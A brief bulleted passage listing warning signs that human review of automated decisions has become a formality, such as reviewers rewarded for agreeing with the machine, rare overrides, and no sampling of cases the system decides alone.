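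- Managers reward reviewers for speed or for agreeing with the machine.
- Reviewers almost never override the machine, or override it just as often after a major change in the software or the cases.
- Nearly all appeals against one kind of decision succeed.
- The organization counts overrides but cannot say how many were right.
- Nobody checks a sample of the cases that the machine decides alone.
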